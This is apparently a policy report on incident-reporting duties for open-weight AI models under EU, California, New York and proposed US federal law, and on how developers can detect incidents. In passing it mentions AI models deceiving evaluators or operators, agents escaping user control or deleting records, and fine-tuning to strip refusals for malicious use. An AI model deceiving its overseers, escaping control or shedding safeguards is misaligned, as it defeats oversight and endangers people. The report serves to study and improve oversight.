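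California also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations. Few open-weight models are likely to exceed that threshold, so this provision may cover most of them. New York's law has no similar provision.

### Confidentiality, summaries and penalties

Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. California may share reports with its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. New York may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to its Attorney General. As in the EU, an injured person's lawyer could still try to get a copy from the developer.

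The public will learn about incidents mainly from annual summaries, which combine the reports and leave out names. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce them from 1 January 2027, and New York's office from 1 January 2028. New York's summaries must also include any recommended changes to the law. Neither state has to separate incidents involving downloaded weights from the rest.

In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents covered by the law, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. New York's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

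New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A company with public weights could make this argument if it were blamed for what someone else did with a copy. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, because the reporting duty does not depend on who was at fault.

### California's first year and New York's new office

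SB 53 requires no public figures before the first annual summary, and individual reports are confidential, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well California's reporting channel worked in 2026. Even a summary showing no incidents might mean only that the harms didn't fit the law's four categories.

New York has named its office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, staff at the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and DIGIT expected to hire more people in the following months.

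By late November New York had opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the governor also launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The state can act against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. The act allows a penalty of $1,000 a day.

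On 17 November, the New York Attorney General's office separately announced an AI safety unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The law firm adds that the office has encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward with complaints. Employees might reveal that a company ignored a known incident, but they can't report attacks that nobody at the company has noticed.

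Smaller frontier developers could easily miss that New York's RAISE Act requires them to report incidents. WRFA's account of the governor's announcement lists incident reporting among the duties of large developers, and The Paypers describes the whole law as applying only to large developers. The National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, correctly includes smaller frontier developers among those who must report. It gives the deadline as 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, while California normally allows 15 days.

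### How the federal bills would change the definitions

Two bills from the summer of 2026 would both require reports to the federal government, in many cases even when there has been no injury.

The 23 June text of Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce designate covered models by their capabilities or other measures, and it sets no fixed compute threshold. An open-weight model below 10^26 operations could therefore be covered if it were dangerous enough. Someone else's fine-tuned version could also be covered, because a person who substantially modifies a covered model would count as a developer if the Secretary found that the changes brought it over a threshold.

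The developer would have seven days to report several kinds of behaviour and capability. It would have to report a model's attempt to deceive its "evaluators or operators", so a copy that deceived the hospital running it would count. This removes the main obstacle in the states' deception category. The developer would also have to report discovering that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, even if nobody had used it for either. That requirement would suit models with public weights better than the state laws do, because a developer can study a capability on its own copy without anyone else's logs.

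The bill also covers near misses, where only luck or other outside circumstances prevented harm. If someone tried to attack a power grid with a downloaded model and failed through incompetence, the developer would have to report the attempt once it knew about it, provided serious harm had been reasonably likely. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting rules.

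Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the second bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It keeps the states' compute threshold and four incident categories, but drops the requirement that incidents involving model weights or loss of control cause death or bodily injury. An agent's escape from its user's control could therefore be reportable even if it harmed nobody.

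This change would make the uncertainty over "unauthorized" much more important for public weights. Suppose a licence prohibits removing safeguards and 2,000 people do it anyway. The state laws require the developer to consider only the cases in which someone was hurt, but the FRONTIER Act might require it to report every case it learned about. A permissive licence would avoid the problem completely, so developers would have a stronger incentive to choose one than under the state laws.

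The bill also adds cyber weapons to the weapons listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. This would cover the case of the gang that supervised its model closely and caused $3 billion in damage. But the model's assistance must be "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything an open-weight model produces is publicly available, since anyone can download the model. The bill's exclusion for public information doesn't treat information from foundation models as public, which suggests that the argument should fail, but clearer drafting would settle the point.

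The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had offered a model only through its own service would therefore have to publish a new report, including its assessment of catastrophic risks, if it later released the weights. Unlike the state laws, the bill would make every frontier developer liable for failing to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

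The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model unless it provided otherwise. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone.

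The developer would still not have to report the death at the clinic under either bill, because the model only missed a decimal point and both bills concern dangerous capabilities, loss of control and catastrophe.

A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would cover a system only if an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developers that give their weights away will seldom reach that threshold.

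### Whether federal law would replace the state laws

Moran's bill has no clause overriding state reporting laws. It would exempt the federal reports from state records requests and bar states from using them to regulate or penalise the developer that filed them. California and New York could still require their own reports, so a developer might have to report the same attack to three authorities under two definitions.

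As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the state duties by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would turn this clause into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text had not been published by 29 November.

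It is hard to predict whether the two states' reporting rules would survive under that version. Their definitions require an injury, while the federal bill's does not, and California allows 15 days to report, while the bill allows 72 hours. The state rules are weaker on those points and could be displaced. The outcome would depend largely on whether the final text compared whole laws or individual provisions.

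None of this is likely to happen before New York's law takes effect. In September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

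The Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal law. If the party follows him, a new bill is more likely to add a federal reporting requirement to the state ones than to replace them.

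## Who must report when someone else has changed or deployed the model?

Several organizations often handle an open-weight model before it causes harm. For example, a developer might publish the weights, a start-up fine-tune them, an inference host run the result, a software firm build it into a product, and a hospital buy the product. The hospital will probably know about an injury first, and the host may have the logs. But the three laws place most of the duty to report on the original developer, which may never have heard of the others.

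### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that changes a model can become the provider of the changed version and take on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Commission appears not to have revised the guidelines since.

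Whether a change is significant depends on the case, but the Commission generally presumes it is if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original used. If they can't estimate it either, they should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 27*).

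Few people who fine-tune a large model will come near this threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to the unofficial figure given earlier. At six operations per active parameter per token, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed a third of 10^25. A start-up that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens of medical text would use about one fifty-thousandth of that. The Commission intended to spare such companies. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson saying that businesses making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened".

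But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, and the modified model may pose a much greater risk than the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could treat a modification well below it as significant. The Commission would then have to identify the modifier, who might have published the model anonymously on Hugging Face.

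According to Orrick, a modifier that does become a provider has duties only for its modification. This limit works well for documentation, because the modifier can describe what it added and leave the rest to the original developer. It is hard to apply to incidents, because nobody can divide a patient's death into parts caused by the original training and by the fine-tuning. Zacherl reproduces a recital from the Code of Practice that limits a modifier's commitments in the same way, but the recital covers only the transparency chapter, and Commitment 9, on incidents, is in the safety chapter. A modifier whose version has systemic risk would be wise to report every serious incident involving that version.

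In most cases, the original provider still has the duty to report. If a modification is too small to create a new provider, the original provider remains the model's only provider. The same applies when another company builds the model into a product without changing it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original provider then keeps the duties for the model, while the product's maker takes on the duties for the system.

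If a modifier does pass the threshold, the safer course is for both the modifier and the original provider to report. The Code requires a report even when a model's involvement led to the harm only indirectly, and much of the new version's ability would still come from the original training. The original provider would therefore have a weak argument that the incident involved somebody else's model.

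A developer can avoid the duties for its model by explicitly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product for sale in the EU, that company becomes responsible for both the model and the product. A licence clause could therefore shift the whole reporting duty to a small software firm that knows nothing about how the model was trained.

### Hosts, product makers and deployers

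The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or help doctors choose a treatment. These rules bind the system's maker, which the Act also calls a provider, and its deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

| Company | Must it report a serious incident to an authority? | Must it tell the model's developer? |
|---|---|---|
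| Inference host running unmodified weights | No, because it did not develop the model | No |
| Maker of a high-risk system | Yes, in the country where the incident happened (Article 73) | No |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Yes, after informing the system's maker (Article 26) | No |
| Maker or deployer of any other system | No | No |

None of these rules has any practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it has no effect until those dates either. For now, providers of models with systemic risk are almost the only companies that must report serious incidents under the Act.

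Even in 2028, the model's developer may not hear about an incident. Article 26 requires a deployer to inform "the provider", meaning the provider of the system. Under Article 73, the system's provider reports to a national authority, which must notify the Commission. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, could therefore know about an incident before the developer does. It could contact the developer, but neither article requires it to.

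Information passes more reliably from the developer to the product maker. Under the Code's transparency chapter, a signatory normally has 14 days to answer a product maker's request for information it needs about the model. The product maker has no matching duty to tell the developer what went wrong. Article 25 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, and suppliers of open general-purpose models are not exempt. The agreement is meant to get the maker the information and help it needs, but the parties could add a promise to share incident reports. However, few companies that download a free model are likely to ask its developer for a contract.

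An agent that tidies up files is probably not a high-risk system, so the logistics company whose agent deleted a crane's maintenance records wouldn't have to report the worker's injury under the AI Act, even after 2028. Oddly, the developer of the weights would have to report the accident if it found out.

### Whose model is a derivative in California and New York?

The two states have no equivalent of the one-third test. Only frontier developers must report, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model will almost never use the 10^26 operations needed to qualify as one. An inference host that only runs the weights hasn't trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer either.

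A stricter reading is possible because the compute count includes the "original training run" as well as later fine-tuning. The National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify models to look closely at their position. But if the original run counted toward the total of whoever did the fine-tuning, a student who fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon on a rented server would become a frontier developer. Neither legislature is likely to have wanted this.

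If anyone has to report an incident involving a derivative, it will usually be the original developer. The developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but it is unclear whether a derivative is still one of "its" models.

The wording mostly suggests that the original developer must still report incidents involving a modified version of its model. A derivative is still a frontier model, because the compute from the original run counts no matter who fine-tunes the weights. There is usually no other frontier developer that it could belong to. The incident category for model weights also covers their unauthorised modification, so the legislators can't have thought that a developer's duty ends as soon as someone modifies its model. The phrase "pertaining to" is also loose enough to cover an incident with a close copy.

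A developer could reply that another company's product doesn't count as the developer's own model just because it was built from the same weights. This argument gets stronger as the changes get larger. If a company merged the weights of three developers' models and trained the result for another six months, it would be hard to call the result any one developer's model. All three developers would have to report the same incident if the reporting duty were read broadly, and none of them would if it were read narrowly.

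Under the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the disaster. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that this definition is the same in both laws. Neither law explains how much is material, but the word doesn't require the developer's contribution to be the largest.

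Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on papers about nerve agents and then uses it to make a nerve agent. The original training probably contributed materially too, because a model that had not already learned a lot of chemistry would have learned little from the papers. The developer could argue that the dangerous knowledge came from the papers, and this argument would be stronger if a much weaker model, given the same papers, could have provided the same help.

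### The governor's memo

When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she issued a memo describing the amendments she had agreed on with the legislature. The memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, says that if an "unaffiliated third party" has modified a frontier model, an incident report about that model "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident.

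Under the memo, the modified model is still a frontier model and its original developer may have an incident report to file, which supports the broad reading of "its". But the memo qualifies the report with "if any", so it doesn't settle whether the developer has to file one. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read the memo as letting companies qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties controlled. That reading goes further than the memo's words, which are about what the developer knows.

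The sentence does not seem to have become law. The amending bill, S8828, replaces the whole of the original act, and the New York State Senate's text of the new article contains nothing like it. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The National Law Review's compliance guide, which covers the rules after New York opened its reporting portal, also mentions no special rule for modified models.

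The omission makes little difference to the contents of a report. New York requires only four items, none of which requires the developer to know who modified the model or how. The developer can say what it doesn't know and file an amended report later. Admitting that it doesn't know how someone else fine-tuned the model is also safer than making a confident guess, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

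The omission matters more for whether the duty exists at all. A court could use the memo as evidence that the law was meant to cover modified models, or it could stress that the legislature passed the amendments without the sentence. New York's new office can make rules, so it could settle the matter before a court has to.

A clause in the enacted law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the company that fine-tuned its model, was responsible for the harm. Private individuals cannot sue over violations of the act, so the clause will matter mainly in cases under other laws, such as an injured person's claim for damages.

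### Three derivatives

In each of these cases, the original is an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so all three laws apply to its developer.

Suppose a Belgian start-up fine-tunes the model lightly on medical notes and sells it to hospitals as an assistant that suggests doses. The assistant suggests a wrong dose and a patient dies. The start-up has used far too little compute to count as a model provider in the EU. But its assistant is almost certainly a medical device, so the start-up must already report the death under the EU's medical device rules. Article 73 will add little, because for medical devices it covers only infringements of fundamental rights. From August 2028, the hospital will have to inform the start-up and the authorities.

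None of these reports goes to the model's developer. If the developer hears about the death anyway, it must report it to the AI Office, because its model was involved. It can add that the fine-tuning may have caused the mistake, but it must still report. If the same thing happened in Albany or Sacramento, neither state's law would require anyone to report it, as with the clinic death in the earlier example.

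An anonymous account creates the second derivative by removing the model's refusals and uploads it under a new name. A terrorist group gets expert-level help from it in making a chemical weapon, which kills 60 people. In the EU, the Commission could decide that the uploader had changed the model's systemic risk enough to become a provider, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to file a report. The original developer must report if it learns that its model was involved, but learning this may depend on technical proof of where the file came from.

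The developer would probably have to report in both states too. The attack killed more than 50 people, and the model's help with the weapon is on the list of conduct that makes a risk catastrophic. All of the model's knowledge of chemistry came from its original training, not from the removal of its refusals, so the developer could hardly deny that publishing the weights contributed materially to the attack. It could leave the modifier's identity blank in its reports.

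In the third case, a company uses distillation, training a much smaller model on the original model's answers to millions of questions. The new model has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Another group uses the new model to make the same weapon, and again 60 people die.

Probably nobody has to report this attack. The company hasn't modified the original's weights, so it is the provider of a new model. That model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Article 55 doesn't apply unless the Commission designates it. The original model arguably led to the deaths indirectly, since the smaller one was trained on its answers, but that reasoning would make its developer responsible for reporting on every model that anyone trained on its answers, including models it had no way of knowing about. More realistically, the developer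 would have to update its own risk report, because the Code can require this after an incident with a similar model.

The two state laws are clearer. Under both, a catastrophic risk must involve help from "a frontier model," and the small model isn't one. New York's original act, however, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The duty to report would have fallen on the company that trained the small model, but only if it had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. The March 2026 amendments dropped the distilled-model provision from the definition.

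### Who should have to report

One view is that the original developer should carry the duty because it knows the model best, including how it was trained, which safeguards were tested and how easily they can be removed. It is also best placed to notice when seemingly unrelated accidents have the same cause. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, an unresolved flaw can make many of those applications fail at once. A regulator would also find it much easier to supervise one developer than the makers of 100,000 derivatives.

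The opposing view is that whoever changes or deploys the model should report, because they control how people use it. They know that an incident has happened, may have the logs, and can switch the system off. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, argue that open release moves the capacity for oversight "from the original developer to the downstream ecosystem". Z.AI has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes open-weight models, but it is hard to dispute that a developer can't see what happens on other people's servers. The fault may also lie in the modification, since even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

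The Commission spared most modifiers from a reporting duty because of the burden on small businesses, which is the usual objection to such a duty. That objection is weaker for the most capable models because, as Tse and colleagues note, running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. A company with those resources can also fill in a four-item form. A duty on modifiers would not make criminals report, and the original developer may be the only company that could report their attacks.

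The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the deployer can report what happened and the developer can explain why the model might have done it. The most useful change would be to require deployers and hosts to tell the model's developer about serious incidents, as Article 26 will require a hospital to tell the maker of its software. This would take little extra work. From 1 January 2027, New York will require every frontier developer, when it releases a model, to publish a way to contact it. California's law, which is already in force, requires identical release reports, according to Morrison Foerster. A hospital could use that contact to warn the developer, but no law requires it to.

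## How can a developer learn of incidents in deployments it cannot see?

A developer usually has to learn of an incident from somebody else, such as a victim, the police or a journalist. The EU's Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to go looking for such news. California and New York ask for much less.

### What the Code asks companies to watch

Measure 9.1 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to look for serious incidents by reviewing outside sources of information and helping other people report incidents to the company or the AI Office. Signatories must also consider the methods in Measure 3.5, which gives eleven examples of post-market monitoring, the gathering of information about a model's use and effects after release.

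| Does the method need control of the deployment? | Measure 3.5 | Measure 9.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs; monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | None |
| Partly | Collecting feedback from end users | None |
| No | Anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; bug bounties; community-run evaluations and public leaderboards; regular talks with affected people; watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; supporting outside research; collecting information on breaches of use restrictions | Reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases; telling modifiers, product makers, users and others where to report |

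A developer can still use most of these methods after publishing a model's weights, but they only work if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the model and mentions it where the developer will see it.

One method is to collect information about breaches of the developer's use restrictions, but this works only if the licence includes such restrictions, and a permissive licence may contain none.

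The Code leaves signatories a lot of choice. Monitoring must be "appropriate", and signatories must take the eleven examples into account, so a signatory could decide against a bug bounty and still comply. The duty to tell people about direct reporting channels applies only if such channels are "available". But a signatory that offers a system built on its own model must monitor the model there.

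Signatories must also normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can provide the first kind of access, but the second may need a separate arrangement if the developer never released that version. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These tests can reveal a dangerous flaw before anyone gets hurt, but they don't detect incidents that have already happened.

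A company may have reasons not to search hard for incidents. The more it finds, the more it must investigate and report, and under the Code the deadline runs from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Code addresses this by making the search itself a commitment, so a signatory that ignored the news for a year would break that commitment even if it never learned of an incident.

### What the state laws ask

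Neither California nor New York lists sources that a developer must watch. Both states' laws rely on the published contact and, for large developers, on what the company promises in its safety framework about identifying incidents. Because the laws set no minimum for searching, a large developer could promise only to check its own logs and read messages from the public.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to a global incident response programme that includes "identifying incidents from both internal and external sources". Meta also promises to update a model's published risk report promptly if a change in circumstances, such as the model's involvement in a major incident, materially alters its assessment. Meta said when announcing the framework that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. Its internal sources would include its own logs when it runs a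 model itself, but it would have to rely on external sources for almost all information about incidents involving downloaded copies.

Developers know about this weakness. Tse and colleagues call post-release monitoring of open-weight models "methodologically underdeveloped" and cite Meta's framework as an example of a developer acknowledging the gap.

### The developer's own service as a sample

A developer that also runs the model as a service gets a sample of what people try to do with the weights.

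Suppose a developer notices that forty accounts have asked its hosted model for help breaking into the same brand of hospital server. Other people are probably asking downloaded copies for the same help. The developer can test how the released weights respond, warn the manufacturer, and watch for news of attacks on those servers.

The sample is skewed, however. Anyone planning a serious crime has reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and can close accounts. The developer's filters will also stop some requests that would succeed on a private copy. The developer can therefore learn what kinds of misuse people attempt, but not how often they succeed elsewhere. If it blocks the forty accounts, some of their owners may download the model, and the developer won't be able to monitor how they use it.

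Tse and colleagues suggest also looking at abuse of comparable closed models. A developer that doesn't run its own service could learn from another company's reports how people might abuse its model. This works only if the other company publishes what it finds and the two models have similar abilities.

Even complete logs leave a lot out. The fullest account of these problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One of its examples is Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with its models. Clio can't definitively determine what a user intended. Logs are also poor evidence of what happened after the model was used. In the earlier clinic example, a log would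 show the misplaced decimal point but not the patient's death.

A developer can see much more if it delays publishing the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then broadened access and offered the model through its own service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote that account. Before the weights are public, the developer can watch real use and still change its plans. But criminals can wait for the weights, and some uses won't appear until other companies have built products on the model.

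### Information from inference hosts

Tse and colleagues describe the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining levers for monitoring use.

A developer could ask a host to report any serious incident and to send a monthly count of the requests it blocked, with the reasons. The host wouldn't have to pass on anything its customers wrote. The developer could then compare several hosts and notice, for instance, that attempts to make malware had tripled since it released a new version.

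The host may not be free to share more than this. Rao and colleagues cite research that found two legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing other information. Some workshop participants also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. A host may worry that telling a developer about an attack will bring bad publicity or drive customers to a host that asks fewer questions.

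The developer has little bargaining power over hosts once the weights are public. It has more before release, because hosts like to offer a new model on its first day. It could give early access and technical help to hosts that agree to share incident notices. This would cover the large commercial hosts but not a criminal's rented server, where the host supplies only the machine and may not know that the machine is running a model.

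### Download counts and lists of derivatives

Hugging Face publishes download counts, which give a rough idea of how widely a model has spread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. The number of new users could be much lower or higher, because an automated testing system might download the same files every night, while an inference host might download them once and serve a million people.

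Download counts can help a developer decide where to look for incidents, though they can't show whether any have happened. If an old version with a known flaw still gets 200,000 downloads a month, the developer has a reason to ask who is using it.

Lists of derivatives are more informative, because uploaders often describe what they have changed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some uploaders advertise this in the model's name, so a developer can find these models with a simple search, test them, and ask the platform about the worst ones. The developer still won't know what anyone did with the downloaded files.

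The lists depend on what uploaders declare, so an uploader can hide a model's origin by leaving out the original model's tag and choosing a new name. The number of uploads is also a problem. Casper and colleagues estimate that monitoring the whole platform might require handling thousands of new models a day.

Technical fingerprints can sometimes show which model a file came from, but developers say little about using them. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. None of it mentioned methods for tracing models after release, though the companies may use such methods without disclosing them.

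### Reports from users and researchers

A reporting form can collect information that no log contains. For example, the clinic's doctor knows that the patient died, and the logistics company's safety officer knows that the crane's maintenance records disappeared. An anonymous form may also encourage employees to report what their employer would prefer to keep quiet.

But these people first have to know that a model was involved and which one it was. The doctor may know only the brand name of the prescription software. Rao and colleagues found that organisations sometimes don't know which AI systems their own staff use, because employees use personal accounts and devices. A developer could reduce the problem by asking product makers to show the model's name and a contact address in their software. A licence could require this, although many people would ignore the requirement.

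People also have to think that reporting is worth the trouble. Rao and colleagues cite research in which users may not report incidents if reporting is too burdensome or if they don't know they can do it. Workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They were professionals, so a patient's family would probably find it at least as confusing.

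A useful form for an open-weight model would include some questions that a hosted service doesn't need: which file the user downloaded and from where, whether anyone had fine-tuned it, whether it was running at a host or on the user's own machine, and whether the user kept the inputs. The answers would help the developer complete several of the nine items in the Code's incident reports. Someone who knows only that the software gave a dangerous dose should also be able to use the form.

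Bug bounties pay people to find flaws, and they suit models with public weights well because a researcher can run thousands of tests at home without hitting a usage limit or getting banned. But a bounty mainly attracts people who enjoy breaking models, and the developer has to define what it will pay for. Paying for new ways around a model's refusals may waste money if anyone can fine-tune the refusals away. The developer would do better to reward reports of flaws that affect honest users, such as an agent that sometimes fails to stop when told to.

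### Incident databases and security research

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. Rao and colleagues name three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database associated with the Partnership on AI, and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A developer can search them for its models' names in an afternoon. Measure 9.1 lists incident databases among the sources to review.

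The databases contain only incidents that somebody has noticed and reported. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a ransomware attack on a hospital is far more likely to appear than a wrong dose at a small clinic. Each database also uses its own criteria, which makes their totals hard to compare. Journalists often write that "an AI chatbot" did something without finding out which model the chatbot used.

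Some harm is hard to record as an incident. Rao and colleagues cite a paper that asks how a database could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and not observable in any single case. If a recruitment tool rejects older applicants slightly more often than it should, no individual applicant can tell. Someone would have to collect and compare many decisions, and a university or regulator is more likely to do that than the developer of the weights.

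Security companies and government response teams provide better evidence about the use of models in malicious software. They collect malicious programs, analyze them and publish their findings. If a program sends requests to a language model, its code may contain the model's name, so a developer that reads these reports can learn about attacks in countries where it has no customers. However, the reports contain almost nothing about medical errors, discrimination or accidents, and a security company may keep its findings private while it protects a client.

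### Scanning for exposed servers

Anyone can also look for models running on the open internet. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a popular free program, and some leave their servers reachable by strangers. Scanning companies contact large numbers of internet addresses and record which ones answer as Ollama does.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project with the scanning company Censys, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,000 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most of the activity came from a persistent core of 23,000 hosts, about 13% of the total. A list of exposed servers therefore goes out of date quickly, but the core hosts stay online long enough for somebody to contact their owners.

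Nearly half of the hosts let a model use tools, for example to run code or reach other systems. A model on one of these hosts can take actions as well as write text, so a mistake or a malicious instruction could have direct effects. SentinelLABS describes the hosts as operating outside the safeguards and monitoring that commercial platforms provide by default.

The total depends heavily on how one counts. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found only 10,600 exposed instances, less than a sixteenth of the larger figure. It counted only instances identified with high confidence, while the joint project added up hosts over most of a year. Censys also checked all 65,535 ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and found more than a quarter of the Ollama instances on ports other than the usual one, where a scan of only the usual port would have missed them.

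A scan mainly helps a developer learn that a particular model is in use at a particular address. An Ollama server can list the models installed on it, although the owner may have renamed them. The scan doesn't show what people ask the model or whether anybody has been harmed. The developer could send its own questions to a stranger's server, but this might break computer misuse laws.

Scans also miss every copy behind a firewall or on a machine with no internet connection, probably including those run by most hospitals and careful criminals. They may also provide little information about the models that the three laws cover, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and many of the exposed servers are likely to be running much smaller ones.

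### How real cases came to light

The four cases in the table, from 2024 and 2025, show how outsiders discover the use of open-weight models. None involved a known death or injury, so they are better evidence about detection than about the incidents that developers must report.

| Case | Who found it | How they identified the model | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, a Chinese military research tool built on Meta's Llama | Reuters | The researchers named Llama in a paper | About five months after the paper |
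| A criminal chatbot built on Mistral's Mixtral | Cato Networks, a security company | The chatbot disclosed its own instructions | About eight months after the seller advertised it |
| LAMEHUG, malware that used Alibaba's Qwen | CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team | The malware's code named the model | About a week after the first warning |
| PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | ESET, a security company | The code named the model | About three weeks after the model's release |

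Reuters found the first case by reading research papers, one of the sources in Measure 9.1. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some with links to the military, had described how they adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Reuters published its story that November. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Meta could say this only because its licence contained such a policy, but it could not switch the model off.

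Cato Networks published its findings on the criminal chatbot in June 2025. Its researchers got access to the bot as a customer would and questioned it until its answers pointed to Mixtral. Casper and colleagues cite this kind of research as evidence that people fine-tune open-weight models specifically for malicious tasks. Mistral could have found the bot the same way if it had been watching the forum where the seller advertised. Measure 3.5 mentions public forums, but there are many of them, and some forums admit only trusted people.

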